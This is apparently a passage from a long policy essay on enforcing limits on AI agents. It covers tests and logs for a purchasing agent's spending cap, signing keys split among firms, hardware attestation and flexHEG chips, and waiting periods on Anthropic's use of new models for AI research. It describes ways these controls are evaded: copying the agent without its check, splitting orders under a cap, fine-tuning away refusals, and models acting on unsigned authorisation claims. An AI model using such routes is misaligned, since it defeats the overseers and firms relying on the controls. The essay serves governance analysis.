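### Turning the failures into tests

The tests below use the purchasing agent's limits. Unless the table lists different values, the cap is $1,000 and the last increase was 14 days ago.

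| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact limits | Requests $1,100, then repeats the test with $1,101, and with $1,100 on day 13 | The check accepts only the first |
| Repeated item | Sends $1,100 and $1,210 in one batch | The check rejects the batch, and the cap stays at $1,000 |
| Empty update | Requests $1,000, then $1,100 on the same day | The first request leaves the date of the last increase alone, and the check accepts the second |
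| Value above the range | Lowers the ceiling to $3,000 while the cap is $4,500 | Automatic payments above $3,000 stop at once |
| Value below the range | Raises the lower bound to $1,500, then requests $1,500 and, in a separate run, $1,650 | The check allows one move to exactly $1,500 and rejects $1,650 |
| Linked values | Requests an alert after 60 complaints in 180 days instead of 10 in 30 | The check rejects both numbers, and the old alert stays in force |
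| Clock error | Sets the clock back a year, then deletes the date of the last increase, then puts that date in the future | In each case the check rejects increases, accepts cuts and notifies a person |
| Emergency tightening | Requests $500 one day after an increase | The check accepts at once, and the date of the last increase does not change |
| Setting without limits | Requests a value for a setting that the firms have not configured | The check rejects the request and writes nothing |

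Some of these results are design choices. For a value below its range, the firms could require a person to make the correction instead of allowing one larger move. They should decide this beforehand, because otherwise the programmer will decide for them. SP-BEAM's method would let the agent go straight to $1,650, because the program would calculate the 10 percent from $1,500.

A clock that jumps forward is harder to handle than one that goes back, because the dates still look plausible. If a faulty time server adds two weeks, the agent can raise its cap early, and the check alone can't detect the error. The program could compare two independent clocks and refuse increases when they disagree by more than a few minutes. Administrators may also need to set the date of the last change deliberately. Sky's administrators can set SP-BEAM's date in the future to block changes for a time, so a mistyped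 year could block them for much longer than intended. For the firms, such a stop should never block cuts.

The rules for batches and emergencies can conflict. If the check accepts or rejects each batch as a whole, an urgent cut will fail when the same batch contains an increase that comes too early. The firms should give emergency cuts their own command and test it during a waiting period, during a clock fault, and while another request is in progress.

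Testers should run the whole set of tests on a copy of the system in its current state. A fresh installation with sensible starting values would not have revealed Aave's problem, which came from a value more than a year old. Testers should also repeat the tests after any change to the limits, because existing values can fall outside a new range.

For one parameter, a computer can go further and test every case. Testing all 4,901 whole-dollar caps from 100 to 5,000 dollars against every whole-dollar request from 0 to 6,000, on each of the first 16 days after an increase, takes about 470 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can easily handle. But this would miss the repeated-item fault in SP-BEAM, which requires two entries in one batch. The tester therefore also has to try sequences and combinations, which quickly become too numerous to cover completely.

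LlamaRisk recommended that anyone giving software authority over a parameter also ask beforehand what happens if it sends the most extreme values its limits permit. The reviewers can answer this without seeing how the software reaches its decisions. For the purchasing agent, they would try jumping to the highest permitted cap and cutting to the lowest, together with the most extreme permitted values of everything else the agent can change. If any combination would do more harm than the firms can tolerate, the limits need changing even if the agent has never behaved badly.

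### What the logs should show

A log entry that said only "accepted, ratio up 3 percent" would have looked normal on 10 March. A useful entry also records what the software asked for and what the change did:

- the time, the sender and the version of the sender's software
- the previous value, the value requested and the value written
- the limits in force and any test that failed
- the effect on results that depend on the value, next to an independent measurement

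For the Aave update, the entry would have shown a requested ratio of 1.2282 but a written ratio of 1.1919, and a cap of 1.194 but a live rate of 1.229. Either mismatch would have justified an alarm. The purchasing agent's log could show each new cap next to the number and total value of orders that would now go out without a signature.

Problems can also appear in a log before the software can change anything. Rekt's *Aave*, an article by anonymous authors, repeats an unconfirmed claim that Chaos Labs' software computed a similar mismatch about a month before the incident, when it was not yet connected to the contract. If the claim is true, a trial period with alarms would have exposed the fault without liquidating anyone. The firms could run a new agent this way for a few months, long enough to include several permitted increases, while the check logs every decision but changes nothing.

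Some faults show up only as the absence of expected changes. The log should therefore list the last real change to each parameter and trigger an alert when a value that should follow the market has not moved for, say, 60 days. It should also count requests that change nothing, since a steady stream of them may mean that somebody is repeatedly restarting the waiting period to block real changes.

People who read the log need enough information to challenge the software's decisions. LlamaRisk complained that it could see the values that reached the blockchain but not the calculations behind them, so it could not verify those calculations independently. The firms should keep the data behind each request, such as the number of orders waiting for signatures, and let someone other than the agent's supplier inspect it.

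For a spending cap, an alarm after the change is soon enough if the firms can tolerate a day of orders at the new value. Aave's borrowers had only about two minutes, so an alarm after the change would have been too late for them. When harm can follow that quickly, the program has to calculate the effect before it writes the new value, and hold the change for a person to review if the result looks wrong.

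## Holding the limit against the owner of the machines

Suppose one of the ten firms, the host, runs the purchasing agent on a server in its own building. The acceptance check runs there too, under an account that the agent cannot use. The host can still copy the agent's instructions, memory and tools to a second machine without the check. If the agent uses a model whose weights anyone may download, the host can copy those as well. If it uses a commercial model over the internet, the host needs only an account with the provider to run the copy.

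The owner can easily remove the check from a copy of the system, and the copy is as capable as the original. A limit can still bind the owner if the copy needs something the owner cannot supply alone, such as access to a shared bank account or a licence for the chip it runs on. The technical proposals differ mainly in what they withhold from the owner.

### Whether a firm can govern itself

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that oversight by the owner does not count as governance. Sawaf calls it *co-located governance*, because the oversight runs on the same computers as the AI system and under the same organisation's authority. On this view, governing requires two separate parties, as refereeing and licensing do. A football team that officiates its own match has no referee, however fair it tries to be. Sawaf adds that a system's evaluation of itself can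 drift along with the system, and that even a perfect internal mechanism could not prove to outsiders that it had worked.

The argument about drift applies only weakly to a numeric limit. Sawaf accepts that an evaluator can be reliable if it is trivially independent of what it evaluates, as a thermostat is of the room. A program that compares 1,150 dollars with 1,100 is nearly as independent, even if it runs on the same server as the agent, as long as the agent cannot write to it.

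The argument is much stronger when the limit has to hold against the owner. The host can edit the comparison and the log, and the other nine firms have only its word that it has not, so the limit does not protect them from the host. It still prevents accidents for an owner who wants it to, so calling it "incoherent" seems too strong.

Sawaf's remedy is a separate layer between the AI system and its users. The layer would monitor all traffic in both directions and apply rules written by public authorities, and the system's operator would not be allowed to produce, host or maintain it. Sawaf presents the design without testing it empirically. The layer would stop the operator from quietly editing the check, but the operator could still connect its staff to a copy of the system whose traffic bypasses the layer.

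The layer therefore depends on the operator's cooperation, the same weakness Sawaf finds in company safety policies and the EU's AI Act. The precedents Sawaf cites, such as financial audits and drug approval, rely on legal penalties for firms that evade them. An outside judge of AI systems would need similar penalties for operators who run an unapproved copy, or a technical obstacle to running one.

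### Splitting the signing key among ten firms

A digital signature is a number computed from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it, and any change to the document makes the signature invalid. *Governable AI* (2025) uses signatures to control which rules an enforcement program will load. A chip in a USB key signs a hash of the rules, and the program rejects any rules that don't match the signature. For shared control, the program can require signatures from M of N authorised people.

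Another method splits a single key. In a *threshold signature*, as *FedPoP* (2025) defines it, each of n people holds a share of the key, and any t of them can produce one joint signature. The verifier cannot tell who took part. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of AI chips that enforce rules, instead describes a program that counts separate signatures. It skips unknown signers and duplicates, and accepts an update once it has k valid signatures. It must skip duplicates because one firm could otherwise sign seven times. Separate signatures would suit the purchasing firms better, because everyone could see who had agreed to loosen a limit.

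Suppose the firms move the acceptance check and its records to their bank, which rejects any payment above the current cap. The agent may still adjust its cap within the fixed bounds, but the bank will change the bounds, the rate limit or the check only if seven of the ten firms sign. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar division for chips, requiring a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to change a parameter within a set range.

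| Action | Signatures needed | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the $5,000 ceiling | 7 | 4 |
| Repair the check's code | 7 | 4 |
| Cut the cap or freeze payments | 1 | 10 |

Any seven of the ten firms can loosen the limit, with or without the host. The six firms that voted for a $50,000 ceiling in the earlier example would be one signature short. In general, n − k + 1 refusals block a change that needs k of n signatures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the number as n − k, which is one too few, because if three firms refuse, the other seven can still sign.

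The four firms that can block a reckless increase can also block a repair. Suppose a bug lets the agent ignore the 14-day interval. The fix requires new code, and the bank cannot compare two numbers to tell whether new code tightens or loosens the limit, so it must require seven signatures. Four firms that like the faster increases could keep the bug in place by refusing to sign.

Four firms closed for a holiday would have the same effect. If each firm has an 80 percent chance of answering within a day, independently of the others, at least seven will answer about 88 percent of the time. About one urgent repair in eight would wait longer than a day, and the true share is probably higher because firms tend to close at the same times of year. Lost keys are a bigger danger. If four firms lose theirs, nobody can change the limits again, or replace the keys if that also takes seven signatures.

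Letting any one firm cut the cap or freeze payments makes a slow repair less dangerous, but it also lets one firm stop the other nine from purchasing. The firms could have each freeze lapse after three days unless four of them renew it, and allow each firm to start only one freeze per quarter.

The bank must check the signatures with an ordinary program, because language models do this unreliably. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested whether models respect proofs of authorisation. In several conditions where nobody could construct a valid proof of a false claim, the Nemotron model still proposed protected actions 40 to 50 percent of the time. In another test, a Llama model acted on unsigned claims in 98.3 percent of cases. Requiring seven signatures limits what a coalition can authorise, but it doesn't stop a model from acting without authorisation.

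### If the host firm copies the agent

Suppose the host now copies the agent and raises the cap in the copy to $50,000. The split key doesn't prevent this. But if the copy tries to spend $12,000 from the shared account, the bank checks the payment against its own record of the cap and rejects it. This works only if the bank applies the cap itself. If it accepted any payment made with the right password, and the password were on the host's server, the copy could spend freely.

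A copy can also do harm without exceeding the cap. The firms chose their cap of $5,000 per order for a single agent. Two agents that each place 40 orders a month at that cap would spend $400,000, twice the loss the firms could survive. The bank's monthly limit prevents this because it covers all payments from the account, whichever agent requests them.

The copy could run up debts in the name of all ten firms with suppliers that deliver first and bill later. These suppliers could ask for an authorisation signed by seven firms before accepting a large order, but most probably would not, so the firms would need a contract that makes the host liable for such orders. If the copy spends only the host's own money, the other firms lose nothing directly, but the host keeps whatever their agent had stored about their purchases.

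A split key therefore protects against a copied agent only where the agent needs the other firms' permission. It can protect a shared bank account, but it would not stop the agent from writing harmful software or manipulating people, since neither requires a signature.

### Proving which software is running

The bank could also refuse to deal with any machine that runs a modified agent. *Remote attestation* would let it identify such machines. The hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result, and the bank can trace the signature to the chip's manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a current line of AI chips. The main processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never holds. The links between chips are also encrypted, and the AI chip releases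 its session keys only after the attestation passes.

This technology exists and is improving quickly. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's early version supported only a single server with certain processors in April 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists lack of support for multiple AI chips as the central limitation, but the Blackwell system encrypts the links between chips. Attesting to a training run on thousands of chips is a much larger task.

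For a self-modifying system, the firms have to decide what to measure. If they measure the agent's instructions, every edit the agent makes will change the measurement, and the bank will refuse to deal with a legitimate agent. The sensible choice is to measure only the fixed program around the agent, which shows that the check was present at launch but not what the agent has learned since. Attestation then protects the check, and other safeguards have to cover the agent's behaviour.

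Recent research treats attestation as a defence against hostile software, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that the hardware behind it is not designed to be secure against someone with physical access to the machine. The host has the server in its own building, so the other firms should not rely on its attestations alone. They could instead rent a machine from a cloud company, which would have physical access but probably a much smaller stake in the price of office supplies.

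Attestation also cannot rule out a copy running elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne note that attestation makes records of past work harder to falsify but does not prevent anyone from using different software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats the search for undeclared computing as a separate task, because an operator could delete or hide the certificates for some of its work.

The acceptance check consists of a few comparisons, which each firm can repeat from the bank's records, so the firms don't need mathematical proofs for it. Such proofs could in theory replace trust in the hardware, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes these methods as "egregiously expensive" for AI.

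### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

A more ambitious approach is to make the chips block unapproved copies from running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two components to AI chips, together called flexHEG. A *guarantee processor* would monitor what enters and leaves the chip and could block work that breaks the rules. A tamper-proof enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys if anyone interfered with it, and could disable the chip permanently. The power to set the rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

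Even if several parties must sign new rules, the owner can decline to install them, and will accept updates that loosen the rules and ignore those that tighten them. Petrie and Aarne propose licences that expire. Each licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use, and the chip stops working if it goes too long without a new licence.

An owner with a three-month licence can ignore a tighter rule for up to three months. This is the reverse of the firms' own arrangement, which delays only increases in the limit. Shorter licences reduce the delay but must be delivered to every chip more often, including chips in data centres kept offline for security.

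Expiry also gives more power to anyone who can refuse to sign. Under the basic scheme in *International Security Applications*, a set of major states must all approve any new rules, and the rules expire after about three months. A single state could shut down every chip by refusing to approve the next version. To prevent this, the scheme lets a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules.

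However, the smaller group could use an extension to avoid stricter rules already agreed. Suppose seven of the ten purchasing firms sign a lower ceiling, and six secretly sign an extension of the old one. At least 7 + 6 − 10 = 3 firms must have signed both. If an extension needed only three signatures, the three firms that had not signed the lower ceiling could extend the old one alone.

The purchasing firms can avoid the problem by numbering their decisions and having the bank reject any decision numbered lower than the latest. A chip with no outside connection cannot do this, because it cannot detect newer decisions. *International Security Applications* suggests keeping each party's signing key in a device that will not sign conflicting decisions, but leaves the details to further research.

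Some rules could be made impossible for any later vote to change. FlexHEG's designers consider a permanent minimum of permitted computing that no coalition could take away. Petrie and Aarne warn that if this permanent part had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the users' cooperation. A fixed ceiling that no number of signatures can change has the same drawback.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, combine a licence with a fixed bound. People affected by an AI agent spend a special currency to support or oppose it, and the result determines how much computing the agent may use in the next period:

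β = D · min(Γ, ρ(S))

Here β is the computing budget in the licence, D is 1 if the agent may run and 0 if not, S is the net support, and ρ(S) is the amount of computing that this support allows. The ceiling Γ comes from external safety evaluations, so no amount of support can raise it. An agent also needs more net support to start than to continue, which prevents it from repeatedly stopping and starting when opinion is close.

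The design has not been built. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a commercial company may have no reason to adopt it unless a regulator requires it. They think it better suits cooperatives, whose members are both the customers and the voters, as in the purchasing example. But a limit on computing would do little for the ten firms, because an order for $12,000 takes about as much computing as one for $12. Chandra and colleagues also exclude agents that could do irreversible harm, and leave open how to stop an agent from manipulating the people who vote on it.

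### How much of the hardware exists

The developers of flexHEG have missed an early target. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set a target of producing chips capable of such guarantees by the end of 2025. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne cited a prototype that measured a chip's power use. They estimated that add-on components or new firmware could be in use within two to four years if these proved easy to integrate. Chips with the mechanism built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work to displace older ones in advanced AI development.

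Enclosures that respond to tampering are already sold for small security devices. Petrie and Aarne found four with the highest rating under the American standard for such equipment. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it produces far more heat and needs regular maintenance.

Work published in 2026 still describes most of the system as a future task. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that current AI chips have no mechanism for expiring licences, and that many chips already in use could not receive one later. Experts from industry, government and civil society ranked a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth among the most important AI security projects (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, *AI Security Priorities*, 2026). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would allow only authorised, signed code on chips that hold protected weights, but it sets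 a requirement for future equipment and does not supply that equipment. The US defence department plans to prototype a secure graphics processor (DoD, *Secure Edge*, 2025).

Most of these projects treat a chip as either permitted or blocked. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose controls that would slow a chip by varying amounts, for instance by restricting its access to memory. Such controls are closer to a numeric limit with a range, and they would let people respond to a suspected problem without shutting the system down. Somebody would still have to decide who may adjust the controls and how many signatures an adjustment requires.

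Even if new chips had all these features, a copy could run on an old one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will remain in use for years with few or no guarantees. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG could govern only the most advanced AI. That might be enough for an international agreement on very large training runs, but it would not help the purchasing firms, whose agent could probably run on a small model and an ordinary server.

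### Weights that resist retraining

If people cannot prevent copying, they might try to build the limits into the model so that every copy has them. Training for *tamper resistance* aims to make a safeguard so hard to remove that an attacker would have to retrain the model almost from scratch. The results so far are poor. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, training on a few harmful examples can be enough to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Even training on harmless material can weaken its safeguards.

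Methods that try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have done no better. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that they have tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Researchers defeated leading methods by training the models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even where the knowledge is gone, a user may be able to restore it through the prompt. Newer approaches look promising, but nobody has demonstrated them on the largest models.

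Even if these methods worked, they would be poorly suited to a spending cap, because the cap is a number in a record outside the model. A developer could train the model to stop working unless it received a cap signed by seven firms. But the owner of the copy could try to train that behavior away, and the tests with unsigned claims suggest that it might be unreliable even before then.

Another way to prevent copying is to ensure that nobody ever has all the weights. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposed spreading a model across many participants, so that extracting a usable copy would take more computing than training a new model. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant holds only part of the model. The parts change over time in a way that keeps the complete model working, but parts collected at different times do not fit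 together.

The scheme assumes that any group of attackers controls only a small share of the computing power. If the ten firms ran such a model and each supplied an equal share, the host would control 10 percent of the computing power and seven firms acting together would control 70 percent. The scheme might therefore protect against the host but would do little against a large coalition. It also prevents any participant from shutting the model down alone, which is the "no-off problem" of the earlier paper's title. A single firm could still have the bank freeze payments, but the agent would go on running.

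## Waiting periods on using AI to build better AI

The companies that build the most advanced AI models are in the same position as the host firm, but on a much larger scale. They hold the weights, control the machines and write their own rules, and they increasingly use their models to develop better ones. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines *recursive self-improvement* in *When AI builds itself* as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and adds that AI has not reached that point.

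Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the term more loosely, for a range of activities that starts with models writing code to filter data. He calls the fully autonomous version "full" recursive self-improvement. On 30 November 2026 he announced a rate limit meant to prevent it.

### The 14-day rule and the proposed law

Anthropic's own waiting period covers "the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", according to Amodei's essay, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. During those days, the company will not use the new model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but safety and security work is exempt. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and may lengthen the wait over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit'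 on AI* in The Straits Times.

He also wants Congress to impose a longer wait on the whole industry. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article critical of the plan, points out that the plan names no bill text, sponsor or committee for this waiting period.

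Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is supposed to keep the loop of AI building better AI from running out of control, and to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining (the first large stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, though that count doesn't measure their severity. This one-time delay doesn't limit later models.

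### What an interval allows without a step limit

Both versions of the waiting period set a minimum interval between generations but no step limit, which would cap how much each generation can improve on the last. The wait is the same whether a new model is slightly better or many times better. If capability had an agreed unit, four generations that each multiplied it by 5 would multiply it by 625, while 26 generations that each raised it by 10 percent would multiply it by about 12. A step limit would be hard to write, however, because no such unit exists and developers learn how capable a model is only after training it.

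If work on each generation can't start until the previous one's waiting period ends, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait allows 6, and a 90-day wait allows 4. These maximums exclude training time and apply only if development depends on the newest model. But Anthropic's rule restricts only that model, so the company's researchers can keep working with the previous one during the wait.

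The time lost therefore depends on how much the new model would have sped up the work. If research runs at speed a with the old model and speed b with the new one, a wait of T days delays the next model by

T · (1 − a/b)

This holds as long as the researchers wouldn't finish the next model during the wait. A 14-day wait delays research by seven days if the new model doubles the speed of research, and causes no delay if the new model doesn't change the speed.

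In a hypothetical series of AI models, each new model requires the same amount of research, which would take 60 days with the starting model's help. Each new model doubles the speed of research compared with its predecessor, and the best model that has completed its waiting period helps with the work.

| Waiting period | Time to develop four new models | Delay caused by the waits | Total length of the three waits |
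|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112.5 days | – | – |
| 14 days | 133.5 days | 21 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 67.5 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 195 days | 82.5 days | 270 days |

The 90-day wait is 50% longer than the 60-day wait but adds only 15 days over the four models, because the company often finishes a model before the previous one becomes available for research. With the 14-day wait, the fifth model would take only 7.5 days, about half the wait. A waiting period on using a model therefore doesn't cap how many models a company can build in a year. To do that, a rule would have to set a minimum time between models.

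Real development would not speed up this smoothly, because training runs take time however good the researchers' AI assistants are. But the example shows that the same 14-day wait can be a serious obstacle or almost none, depending on how much each model contributes to the next.

### How much AI already speeds up the work

The best outside evidence on how fast AI development is accelerating comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential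 RSI in 2027*). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the change. They attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but warned that this figure is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index could exaggerate real progress because it measures tasks that are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff told the researchers that AI mainly assists people and does little of the work entirely on its own.

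If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on computing power and methods, and computing power did not grow faster than before, so doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Each further improvement is also harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

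Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. If they were right, and research speed rose in proportion, keeping the newest model out of research for 14 days would delay progress by about seven days. If labour is only half of what research needs, as Cotra assumes, the delay would be about four days.

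The dates of recent training runs are firmer evidence. Anthropic finished three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October, roughly one to two months apart. If the rule had applied to all three, a 14-day wait would have let the July model join capability research by mid-August at the latest. A 60-day wait would have kept it out until late August or September, and so out of most of the work on the second model. A 90-day wait would have kept it out of most of the work on the third as well. The proposed law would thus have changed Anthropic's work this year considerably more than the company's own rule.

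METR's researchers saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though they were not confident about this. If progress keeps accelerating, models will speed up research more, and each day of waiting will prevent more progress. But research with the older models permitted during the wait will be faster too.

### Whether to stop, slow down or leave the pace alone

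Amodei wants to slow AI development but opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make models safer. Waiting periods would have to be long to provide that much time. Six 60-day waits total 360 days, but would delay progress by that much only if nobody made any progress during them.

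Häggström, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, calculates how long Anthropic's own rule would delay a loss of control. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where the company could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would postpone that point by 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic, partly because it assumes no progress during the waits. If each new model doubled the speed of research and the older ones stayed in use, the waits would postpone that point by at most 42 days.

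He concludes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei will not adopt the longer wait alone. The two disagree partly about the size of the danger and partly about what would happen after one company stopped, which the length of the waiting period does not determine. Stopping would achieve little if a less careful rival took the company's place, but it could gain much more than 84 days if it persuaded others to follow or brought in regulation.

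Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, Common Dreams reports. The bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Such a ban is a fixed bound, whereas a waiting period only affects how soon developers reach a dangerous capability. But a ban requires someone to measure how close a model is to the bound, which would be difficult without an agreed unit of capability.

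Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called even the 60- to 90-day periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so they could end up endorsing dangerous work if they approve models one at a time. Their objection applies more to Amodei's proposed safety thresholds than to the wait, since an agency can enforce a 90-day wait without predicting what a model will do.

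Other critics fear the regulator. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that Amodei says much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. The agency's power to lengthen the wait "substantially" gives these fears some basis. Congress could cap the wait at, say, 180 days and require a new law for anything longer. A cap would protect companies from an overreaching agency, but it would also limit the response to a model that people needed longer to understand.

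A company that waits voluntarily gives its competitors time to catch up or move ahead. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI published its own statement about keeping people in control on the day of Amodei's announcement, but according to Tech Trenches, the statement contained no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body. A law would spread the delay across American companies but would not bind foreign ones.

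### Which models and which work the wait covers

Whoever applies the rule must first decide whether a model "advances the frontier". If developers compared each version only with the one before, they could release a large improvement as several small ones without triggering a wait, just as the purchasing agent gets round its cap by splitting an order. A better test compares each version with the last model that went through a full wait, so that small improvements add up.

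The rule also needs to define when the wait starts. If the 14 days begin only when training ends, a company could use an early version of the model for capability research while training continues. The rule should cover a model from its first usable version until 14 days after the last stage of training.

The exemption for safety work creates the hardest cases. A program that finds bad training data may make the next model both safer and more capable. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, so work by a safety team could easily end up in software that capability researchers also use. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself whether a task counts as safety work, although Amodei suggests in his essay that an outside evaluator could decide.

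Anthropic could enforce much of the rule with permissions. For 14 days, only listed safety and security accounts could run the new model, and its code would stay out of shared training software. This would be safer than relying on every researcher to classify each task correctly. However, a useful security fix might also have to wait unless a person outside the capability teams approved an exception.

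According to NDTV Profit's summary of his September essay, Amodei wrote that limits on computing power and on using AI to improve AI may be easier to get round than tests of how a model behaves. He therefore also proposed checkpoints, at which a model that reaches a certain capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before its developer could advance or deploy it. Progress would then depend on evidence about the model as well as on elapsed time, but the reliability of that evidence would depend on the quality of the safety tests.

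### What outside evaluators can check

Outsiders cannot observe a breach of the 14-day rule, because the new model runs on Anthropic's machines and the public may not know it exists. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei does not say in his essay that anyone will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model, or publish the record.

The people most likely to check are *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September, Anthropic committed to hosting them, and it has begun working with them. Amodei wants them to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. They would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions.

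To check compliance with a waiting period, inspectors would rely mainly on a complete log of the jobs that ran each model, with the time, account and stated purpose of each job. They could compare the log with records of computing use and read a sample of the exempt work. They would also need a list of all models in training, because a log for one model would not reveal a breach involving another. If they found that a restricted model had done capability research on day nine of the waiting period, they could report it without revealing any valuable methods.

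METR's study of Anthropic's pace was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, but it gives some idea of what access can achieve. The researchers saw spending on AI agents and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

This access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said a speedup above that factor was plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was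 low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers cannot verify most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable ground for withholding research methods, but not for withholding the dates and job categories that show whether a company had observed a waiting period.

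Breaches that evaluators find also need to have consequences. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. METR can publish a finding, which may embarrass a company, but it cannot fine the company or stop a training run. In a longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when it called for restraint. Its shares have since begun trading, so it now has outside shareholders who may question why a useful model is not being used.

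### When a developer rewrites its own limit

Anthropic can also change the rule without breaking it, as it has changed earlier commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. The first version, published in September 2023, promised that Anthropic would define the fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. When the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, it had defined capability thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed warning signs it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked.

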